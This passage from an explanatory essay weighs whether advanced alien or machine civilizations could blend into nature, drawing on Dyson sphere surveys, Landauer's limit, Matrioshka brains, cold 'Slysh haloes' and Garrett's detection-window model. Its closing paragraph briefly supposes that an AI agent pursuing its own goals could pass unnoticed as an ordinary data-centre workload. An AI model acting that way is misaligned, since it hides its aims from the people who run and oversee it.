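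These limits are loose. A civilization that used a tenth of its galaxy's starlight would have gone unnoticed in most galaxies, and one that used a few percent could stand out only in a galaxy nearly free of dust. The search would also miss energy emitted in any form other than heat at WISE wavelengths.

Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala in Sweden, looks for Dyson spheres around single stars. In 2024 its astronomers compared about five million stars within 1,000 light-years with models of stars with partial spheres, and found seven candidates. All were M dwarfs, the small, cool stars that make up most of the stars in the galaxy. The best-fitting spheres would have intercepted 7% to 17% of the starlight, at temperatures of 100 to 275 K. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found nothing odd about the stars. The ones with spectra showed no sign of youth. Young stars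 can have disks of dust, which might have explained the heat. The team added three weaker candidates, making ten, labelled A to J.

The most likely explanation is a chance alignment. WISE blurs together anything within about 6 arcseconds at 12 micrometres, and within about 12 at 22 micrometres, so a dusty galaxy far behind a star can seem to be part of it. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2025), in *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere*, used radio telescopes to study one such source, an active galaxy more than 5 arcseconds from candidate G.

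Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, then pointed the James Webb Space Telescope at D and E. They found a galaxy about 1 arcsecond from each star. At 15 micrometres, the star supplied only about 2% of the light in D and about 10% in E. A Dyson sphere of the predicted temperature would be less than a hundredth of an arcsecond across, far too small to appear as a separate object.

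In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026), Ren, Garrett and colleagues checked whether the infrared light from the other candidates was centred on their stars. They found significant contamination in B and C, suggestive evidence of it in A, and marginal evidence in F, H and J. That leaves only candidate I with no obvious sign of a background source, which is weak evidence for a sphere because D had passed the same test and had no radio source either.

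The expected number of such coincidences in the 2024 search was two or three. This figure came from multiplying the chance of a suitable galaxy lying behind any one star, about 12 in a million, by the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths. But WISE may have detected some of those stars at those wavelengths only because a galaxy was adding its light. Applying the same odds to all five million stars gives about 60 cases, although the project's other filters would have removed many of them.

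The surveys therefore rule out civilizations that reprocess nearly all the light of any of those 100,000 galaxies, and as of late 2026 they have produced no confirmed Dyson sphere. They do not rule out partial spheres in general, because dusty young stars look much like them and the limits the project published in 2022 were weak except for spheres that enclose most of their star. Planet-bound civilizations are far too faint for these surveys to detect. The supposed spheres around the M dwarfs would have handled around 10²⁴ watts, ten million times the maximum for a civilization that hides in its planet's sunlight.

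In these cases nature was mistaken for technology, the reverse of what the dictum describes. Djorgovski (2025), in *Imagining the Alien*, sees the challenge as telling artificial sources of heat from natural ones, such as dust-obscured stars. Astronomers could therefore catalogue a real sphere as a natural source, even if its builders had not tried to hide it.

### Messages that look like heat

Physics gives the dictum better support for signals. *The Physical Limits of Communication*, by Lachmann, Newman and Moore, asks how much information a sender can transmit with a fixed amount of energy. The paper appeared in the *American Journal of Physics* in 2004, seven years before Schroeder's post, with the subtitle "Why any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from noise".

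They started from Claude Shannon's measure of information,

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of sending message i. Apart from a constant, this is also the formula for entropy in thermodynamics. Finding the most informative radio transmission for a given energy is therefore the same mathematical problem as finding the state of highest entropy for light of that energy. Physicists already knew the answer, which is black-body radiation, the glow of a warm object. To a receiver without the code, an optimal message is indistinguishable from that glow. Looking for patterns would not help, because any pattern that gave the message away would be capacity the sender had failed to use.

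Here technology imitates nature as a by-product of efficiency, with no intent to hide. The resemblance requires the sender to encode information in the direction of the light as well as in its energy, timing and polarization. If the sender doesn't know where the receiver is, or the receiver cannot measure direction finely enough, the most efficient transmission has a different spectrum, which astronomers could easily tell apart from that of ordinary black-body radiation. The transmission's intensity at photon energy ε is proportional to ε/(e^(ε/T) − 1), whereas that of black-body radiation is proportional to ε³/(e^(ε/T) − 1).

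Distance makes the first condition hard to meet. Because of diffraction, sending information in the direction of 1-micrometre infrared light over four light-years would require a transmitter and a receiver each roughly 200 kilometres across. Lachmann and colleagues also stress that their argument is a thought experiment, which sets an upper limit but doesn't show how to reach it. A civilization that wanted strangers to notice its signal would also put recognizable patterns in it.

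### Every civilization and every probe

Even if civilizations can hide, the dictum explains the Great Silence only if practically all of them do. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* uses the term "monocultural fallacy" for the common mistake of assuming that a habit one culture might plausibly have is shared by every culture of every species for all time. Settlements around different stars would struggle to keep a common policy, since messages between them could take longer than a lifetime. If each of 100 independent civilizations had a 99% chance of staying hidden, the chance that all of them did would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 civilizations, it would be about 0.004%.

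The best reply is that the causes may not be independent. *Fermi's Paradox* recommends explanations with few causes, and a law of physics would be a single cause acting everywhere. If physics made every civilization blend in, the multiplication above would not apply. But the physics of waste heat limits only what a civilization can do with a given amount of energy, not how much energy it takes. A civilization that halved the energy needed for each task could use half as much energy, or it could do twice as many tasks.

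A defender could also say that the exceptions are young civilizations, visible only briefly before they become efficient. On Crawford's figures, this could explain why radio searches have found nothing. If one technological civilization arose in the galaxy every year and each were detectable for 1,000 years, about 1,000 would be detectable now. The nearest would probably be several thousand light-years away, plausibly beyond the reach of radio searches so far. But over the galaxy's history about ten billion would have come and gone, and any of them could have sent out probes like Wiley's. For the defense to hold, those probes must also have gone unnoticed, including any that outlived their makers or broke down.

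Crawford also considers whether the evidence is already visible but unrecognized. He quotes Stanisław Lem's novel *Fiasco*, in which astronomers count everything as natural unless it is clearly artificial, so each new theory in astrophysics makes an intentional signal harder to prove. He takes this warning seriously but doubts that it explains why we have found no other civilizations, because some might want to be found and nobody could have missed an ancient colonization of the Earth.

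### What silence can and cannot show

Nielsen (2025), in *The Rest is Silence*, argues that a lifeless universe and one full of civilizations we haven't yet found are "empirically equivalent" at present, meaning that no current observation can decide between them. A small calculation shows what this does to the dictum. Take three possibilities and give each a prior probability of one third: we are alone, other civilizations have blended in, or other civilizations are visible. Silence is certain under the first two. Under the third, suppose that our searches would have missed everyone one time in ten. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the chance of silence and divides by the total:

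| Possibility | Prior | Chance of silence | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1/3 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Blended in | 1/3 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Visible | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The silence makes visible civilizations less likely but doesn't change the relative likelihood of the other two possibilities. How much less likely depends on how thoroughly we have searched. If the searches had a 90% chance of missing visible civilizations, their probability would fall only to 0.31.

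Schroeder's defenders can reply that the priors shouldn't be equal. If separate evidence had shown that civilizations are common, so that "alone" started at 0.1 and the others at 0.45 each, the silence would raise "blended in" to about 0.76. The argument is valid in that form, but nearly all its support comes from the separate evidence, which nobody has yet.

If the dictum means only that advanced societies waste little, better instruments might still find one. But if it means that their technology imitates nature perfectly, no observation could refute it. Clarke's original law invites the opposite error of crediting advanced technology with whatever science has not yet explained. The Ĝ papers call this "aliens of the gaps".

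There is another rival explanation besides our being alone. Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, proposes that the galaxy contains a modest number of civilizations whose technology levels off somewhat above ours, without Dyson spheres or powerful beacons that run for millions of years. Corbet answers the problem of exceptions by arguing that physical limits apply to every civilization, whatever its biology or politics. He points to signs that progress is slowing, such as a finding that papers and patents have become less disruptive. But even if technology has a limit, nothing shows that it would rule out a Dyson sphere, which could be a very large swarm of ordinary solar collectors.

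Probes are also a problem for Corbet, who calls them perhaps the weakest part of his argument. He suggests that civilizations stop exploring because they get bored after meeting enough others stuck at the same level, and because they fear that self-replicating machines might turn dangerous. This explanation again requires every civilization to make the same choice.

Corbet's proposal makes a different prediction from Schroeder's. Civilizations a little ahead of us would still leak radio signals, and Corbet says the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope now under construction, might detect an Earth-like source up to 200 parsecs (about 650 light-years) away. He roughly estimates that the galaxy has 100,000 civilizations. If they are scattered evenly among the stars, the nearest should be about 400 light-years away. Corbet therefore expects contact within a historically short time, while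 Schroeder's dictum, read as a claim that advanced technology wastes nothing, predicts continued silence. A beacon, a Dyson sphere or an alien artifact in the solar system would disprove Corbet's proposal, and a Dyson sphere would also count heavily against Schroeder's.

Crawford reduces the choice to "the zoo hypothesis or nothing". Either civilizations are deliberately hiding from us, as zookeepers might hide from the animals, or they have always been very rare. He leans towards rarity, because many independent civilizations would be unlikely to follow the same rules about hiding. Schroeder's civilizations fit neither description, since they are common and unintentionally invisible, but they would be subject to the same searches.

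Among those searches, Crawford sees a special advantage in looking for artifacts in our own solar system. A radio search can succeed only if the signal arrives while we are listening, whereas the surfaces of moons and planets may preserve evidence from billions of years. He also cites recent work suggesting that abandoned Dyson swarms grind down, which weakens Ćirković's objection that large structures should outlast their builders. But the grinding would produce dust, as would any large industry in space. Starlight would push the smallest grains into interstellar space, and some could drift into our solar system even if the civilization that produced them hid everything else. Crawford therefore proposes searching lunar soil for micrometre-sized specks of unusual alloys.

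## Machine civilizations and the visibility of advanced AI

Many SETI writers expect the oldest civilizations to be post-biological, meaning dominated by machine minds rather than evolved organisms. The historian of science Steven Dick made the case in 2003 with what he called the Intelligence Principle. He argued that cultures put the growth of knowledge and intelligence first, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". Ćirković and Bradbury adopted the principle in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* and compared the arrival of machine minds with earlier turning points in evolution, such as the first multicellular life and the invasion of the land.

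The ages of planets strengthen the case. On Earth, little more than a century separates the first radio transmitters from today's AI, while a typical Earth-like planet is nearly two billion years older than ours. If other species build thinking machines at anything like our pace, hardly any of them would be between radio and AI at a given moment. But humans, the only known example, haven't completed the change to a machine civilization, and some civilizations might decide against it. Ćirković and Bradbury avoid part of this difficulty by leaving open whether advanced civilizations will consist of computers or only use them. Either kind would have to get rid of its computers' heat, and most predictions about whether we could see them start from that requirement.

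### Star-sized computers and expanding machines

In 1997 Robert Bradbury proposed the Matrioshka brain, a computer the size of a planetary system. It is named after Russian nesting dolls because it consists of several Dyson spheres, one inside another, around a single star. Darling's *Matrioshka brain* describes the shells as largely "computronium", material arranged at the atomic scale to process information. According to Boing Boing's *A computer the size of a star would nest Dyson spheres*, the innermost shell is nearly as hot as the star. Each further shell runs on waste heat from the one inside it, and the outermost is close to the temperature of interstellar space.

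Because energy use gives off heat, the outermost shell would still radiate about as much power as the star. Schroeder therefore had a reason in 2011 to treat the apparent absence of Matrioshka brains as evidence against that picture of the future. This evidence was weaker than it looked, because searches for waste heat have almost entirely targeted structures at about 100 to 600 K, as the Manchester astronomer Michael Garrett points out in *Slysh haloes* (2026). They would have missed a Matrioshka brain with an outer shell at 10 K.

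The Planck satellite, which mapped the sky at longer wavelengths, could have recorded a complete 10 K shell around a Sun-like star from about 8,000 light-years away. The shell would be about 50 times as wide as Neptune's orbit. Garrett argues that any such shells within that range are already in the catalogues, but astronomers may not have told them apart from natural cold clouds.

An AI that kept harnessing more stars to power its computer would change how its whole galaxy looks. The infrared survey of 100,000 galaxies found none where nearly all the starlight was being absorbed and re-emitted as heat. The surveyors were looking for civilizations of any kind, but one can infer that AIs that turn everything within reach into warm computing machinery are rare or absent in those galaxies.

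Garrett suggested that AI could end most civilizations before they settle a second planet, making it a "Great Filter", a barrier that hardly any civilization gets past. This seems to explain why we haven't detected other civilizations only if the AI also dies out or stays at home, since a surviving AI could expand in its makers' place.

In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) argues that the silence is informative even if expanding machines are discreet. He considers a civilization whose AI can run and extend an industry in space with little help from living beings. A 10-kilogram probe moving at 1% of the speed of light carries about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, roughly the sunlight that crosses a square kilometre of space near the Earth in nine hours. One launch a year for 10,000 years would be enough to send a probe to every star system within 100 light-years.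 If each successful probe then built two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion of them within a few million years.

Ivliev reasons that probes would take so few resources that some civilization would surely send them, as insurance and to preserve what it knows. He is answering Sergey Popov, who proposed in 2026 that rational AIs might see no point in expansion if its main motives were prestige and romance. Since nobody has found any probes, Ivliev concludes that old, stable civilizations with this kind of industry probably never arose within reach of us. But he predicts that the probes would be small and quiet, and astronomers have barely begun to look for ten-kilogram objects in the solar system. We therefore have much weaker evidence against AIs that send out a few small machines than against AIs that consume whole galaxies.

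### Cold places instead of habitable planets

Ćirković expects machine minds to look for metals, energy and low temperatures. *Stapledon’s Hawk* (Centauri Dreams, 2022) quotes the conclusion he draws for SETI in his 2018 book: "Surveying warm, wet places would not make much sense."

The preference for cold comes from a limit on computing that the physicist Rolf Landauer found in 1961. Erasing one bit of information releases at least

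E = kT ln 2

of heat, where T is the computer's temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. That is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K and 9.6 × 10⁻²³ joules at 10 K, so a computer working at the limit gets thirty times as many operations out of each joule at the lower temperature. Refrigeration would cost energy of its own, which makes it better to move somewhere already cold.

Ćirković and Bradbury conclude that advanced civilizations will move towards the outskirts of the Milky Way, where there is less starlight to warm their machines. They picture compact "city-states" instead of empires, with little interest in talking to minds trillions of times less capable than their own. These civilizations would be hard to detect because they are small and efficient, and because SETI has mostly searched elsewhere. Ćirković and Bradbury admit that their most controversial assumption is that all advanced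 civilizations, however different, would want to compute as efficiently as possible.

The gain from such a migration may also be modest. By their own estimate, the number of operations per joule in the outermost part of the galaxy rises with the square root of distance from the centre, so going twice as far out adds about 40%. Garrett applies the same reasoning within a single planetary system, where the gain requires less travel. A body at the Earth's distance from the Sun settles at about 278 K and one a hundred times farther out at about 28 K, so a machine civilization could become ten times as efficient without leaving its planetary system.

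Garrett also disputes the idea that cold machines must be faint, since cooling them only spreads the same power over a larger area. To shed one watt, a thin panel that radiates from both sides needs about 0.001 square metres at 300 K, 11 at 30 K and 425 at 12 K. He calls a swarm of such panels around a star a "Slysh halo", after the astronomer V. I. Slysh, who proposed searching for cold Dyson spheres in 1985. (Wright's case for small, hot spheres assumes that building material is scarce. Garrett replies that energy might be the scarcer resource for a long-lived civilization.)

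Garrett estimates that existing surveys could in principle detect a halo 33 light-years away if it emitted about 7 × 10¹⁹ watts. That is less than a five-millionth of the Sun's output, but more than three million times what humanity uses. The panels would weigh about a fifth as much as the dwarf planet Ceres. A cold AI could therefore go unnoticed while using far more energy than we do, but it could not use a large share of its star's light and stay faint. The visibility of machine minds depends more on how much computing they do than on how cold they run.

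Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Ćirković proposed that civilizations might lie dormant until the universe has cooled and each joule can power more computation. Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied that the present universe already has ample room for waste entropy, so they would not necessarily gain anything by waiting. Garrett notes that even dormant civilizations would need some working machinery to maintain them.

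The physicist Frank Wilczek has also argued that advanced machine intelligence would work best in the cold and dark. Centauri Dreams' *Computation Between the Stars* (2018) grants that such minds might be "utterly inconspicuous", but argues that the biological societies before them should have left detectable traces. This objection is much weaker if the biological stage is brief.

### A window of twenty doublings

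Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, tries to work out how brief. He argues that the lifetime of a civilization matters less than the time during which our instruments could recognise its technology. He represents a civilization's technological level by a number K that grows exponentially,

K(t) = K₀e^(αt)

where K₀ is the starting level and α is the rate of growth. We can detect its technology only between a lower level K_min, below which its signals are too weak, and an upper level K_max, above which it uses physics or methods we don't know. The time it spends between the two is

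τ = (1/α) ln(K_max/K_min)

Garrett assumes that a technology improves about a millionfold before it becomes obsolete. A millionfold improvement is about twenty doublings, so the window lasts about twenty doubling times:

| Pace of progress | Doubling time | α per year | Detection window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-industrial | 100 years | 0.007 | about 2,000 years |
| Late 20th century | 25 years | 0.03 | about 500 years |
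| Early AI era | 5 years | 0.14 | about 100 years |
| Self-improving AI | under 1 year | 1 or more | 20 years or less |

Even a billionfold improvement would make the window only 50% longer. Carl Sagan raised a similar possibility in 1973. According to Koberlein's *Don't Blink* (2025), Sagan put the limit at about a thousand years, judging by the pace of human history.

Garrett then puts the length of this window into the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations by multiplying factors such as the rate of star formation and the fraction of planets with life. With optimistic values for the other factors, he gets about one detectable civilization in the galaxy for every 100 years the window lasts. If it lasted 20 years, there would usually be none, even if the galaxy were full of older civilizations. Searches would also be more likely to find civilizations that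 develop slowly, because their windows stay open longer.

*SETI's blind spot* (Garrett, 2026) uses radio on Earth as its main example. A small number of powerful narrowband transmitters dominated our radio emissions from about 1930 to 1990. Since then, huge numbers of weak, broadband digital devices have taken over, but most SETI searches still listen for the older kind of signal.

The model describes well how one technology replaces another. It is less convincing for a whole civilization, because K_max is an assumption. The equation gives the time needed to reach that level but doesn't show that anything disappears there. K does not measure energy, but a calculation with energy shows the problem. Doubling humanity's power use twenty times would raise it from 2 × 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁹ watts, about 200 times the sunlight the Earth absorbs and within a factor of four of Garrett's own threshold for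 a nearby halo. A civilization could therefore stop using recognisable radio and become easier to find by its heat.

Garrett makes this exception himself, saying that waste heat from megastructures could remain detectable for millions of years whatever technology produced it. He wants more searches for it. He also allows for beacons that outlast their builders and for civilizations that choose to stop developing. Wong and Bartlett feared that fast growth might instead end in collapse, and noted that exchanges between artificial agents could speed up that growth.

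Garrett shares Schroeder's view that SETI is in part a search for our own future, but in his account we miss other civilizations because their technology is unfamiliar. This is closer to Clarke's "indistinguishable from magic" than to Schroeder's "indistinguishable from nature".

### Minds in the laws of physics

In Stanisław Lem's story "The New Cosmogony", the first civilizations, which Lem calls the Players, arose billions of years ago and have been adjusting the laws of physics to their advantage ever since. Centauri Dreams stresses that their work is in plain view, and that "we do observe it as nature itself".

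The astrophysicist Caleb Scharf reached a similar position in his 2016 Nautilus essay *Is Physical Law an Alien Intelligence?* He starts from Clarke's law and the idea that machines will one day understand living things down to their atoms. A civilization with such machines could copy itself into another material. Scharf suggests dark matter, the unseen 27% of the universe's mass and energy, where the civilization would be safe from exploding stars because light and other radiation pass through dark matter. He also wonders whether living things sped up the universe's expansion about five billion years ago to cool the universe and make room for their waste heat. In his most extreme version, life "might be the equations".

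Scharf presents these ideas playfully, and when he asks how anyone could have sped up the expansion of the universe, he answers "Beats me". They are still useful as a limiting case. Astronomers have measured the pull of dark matter on galaxies and the acceleration of the expansion, so we would already have observed the effects of the supposed civilizations and taken them for physics. Treating gaps in our theories as evidence for these civilizations would repeat the "aliens of the gaps" error.

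### Winds and aquifers

Schroeder wrote about AI embedded in nature before he wrote about invisible aliens. His first novel, *Ventus* (2000), is set on a planet made habitable by AIs called the Winds, which are spread through its air, water, soil and animals. The Winds were supposed to serve the human settlers but failed to recognise them, and they now destroy any advanced machinery the settlers build. From another star, Ventus would presumably look like an ordinary living planet, but its inhabitants know the Winds have purposes because the Winds act against them.

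The novel also introduced thalience, the idea of machines with their own view of the world, which by 2010 had grown into rewilding. In the interview that Solar Ricardo published, Schroeder talks of giving natural systems intelligence through sensors, Internet connections and legal standing. If a corporation can be a legal person, he says, so can a natural system. He mentions a new constitution that lets people go to court on nature's behalf. (He names Paraguay, but probably means Ecuador, which adopted such a constitution in 2008.)

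Schroeder contrasts this with "the Terminator model of intelligent machines taking over". In his version, the local aquifer takes over. Singularity Weblog's *Karl Schroeder the singularity is an old idea keep moving forward* reports that he considers a technological singularity, or runaway progress driven by AI, possible but not probable.

An aquifer monitored by sensors and represented by a lawyer would add very little heat to its surroundings. Its neighbours would treat it as a party with interests because a court had told them to, but a distant astronomer would not know about the court and could at best detect the water.

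### Footprint and agency

The dictum conflates detecting a system's physical footprint, such as its heat, size or emissions, with recognising its agency, meaning that it has goals and acts on them. A large footprint is neither necessary nor sufficient for recognising agency. Astronomers could catalogue a huge, cold artificial shell as a gas cloud without recognising any agency. A narrowband radio beacon may use little power, but it would quickly suggest a sender because nature so rarely produces such signals.

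A working computer has to give off the energy it takes in, but no physical law requires its emissions to look artificial. An advanced AI would therefore probably find it easier to pass for something natural than to leave no trace. This is an inference from the physics of heat, since nobody has observed such an AI.

Garrett proposes several tests to distinguish Slysh haloes from natural sources. Solid panels radiate better than dust at long wavelengths, so a halo's spectrum should fall off less steeply than dust's. The halo's temperature should be inversely proportional to the square root of distance from its star, and the halo should lack the spectral lines of cold gas and move across the sky with the star. A source that passed every test would be a strong candidate for engineering, but the tests couldn't establish that anything there was thinking. A panel in steady sunlight radiates what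 it absorbs whether or not its circuits work, so a halo of dead computers would look the same as a working one until the panels broke up or drifted apart.

Present AI is also easy to see in some ways and hard to see in others. Its largest data centres draw hundreds of megawatts, and anyone with satellite pictures can find them. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) says that American data centres may need more than 100 gigawatts by 2035, and that SpaceX has applied to launch a million solar-powered computing satellites. But a building's heat doesn't reveal what its chips are doing, and an AI agent pursuing its own goals could look from outside like any other customer's workload. Even a hundred gigawatts is only about a millionth of the heat the Earth radiates, far too little for an astronomer at another star to notice.
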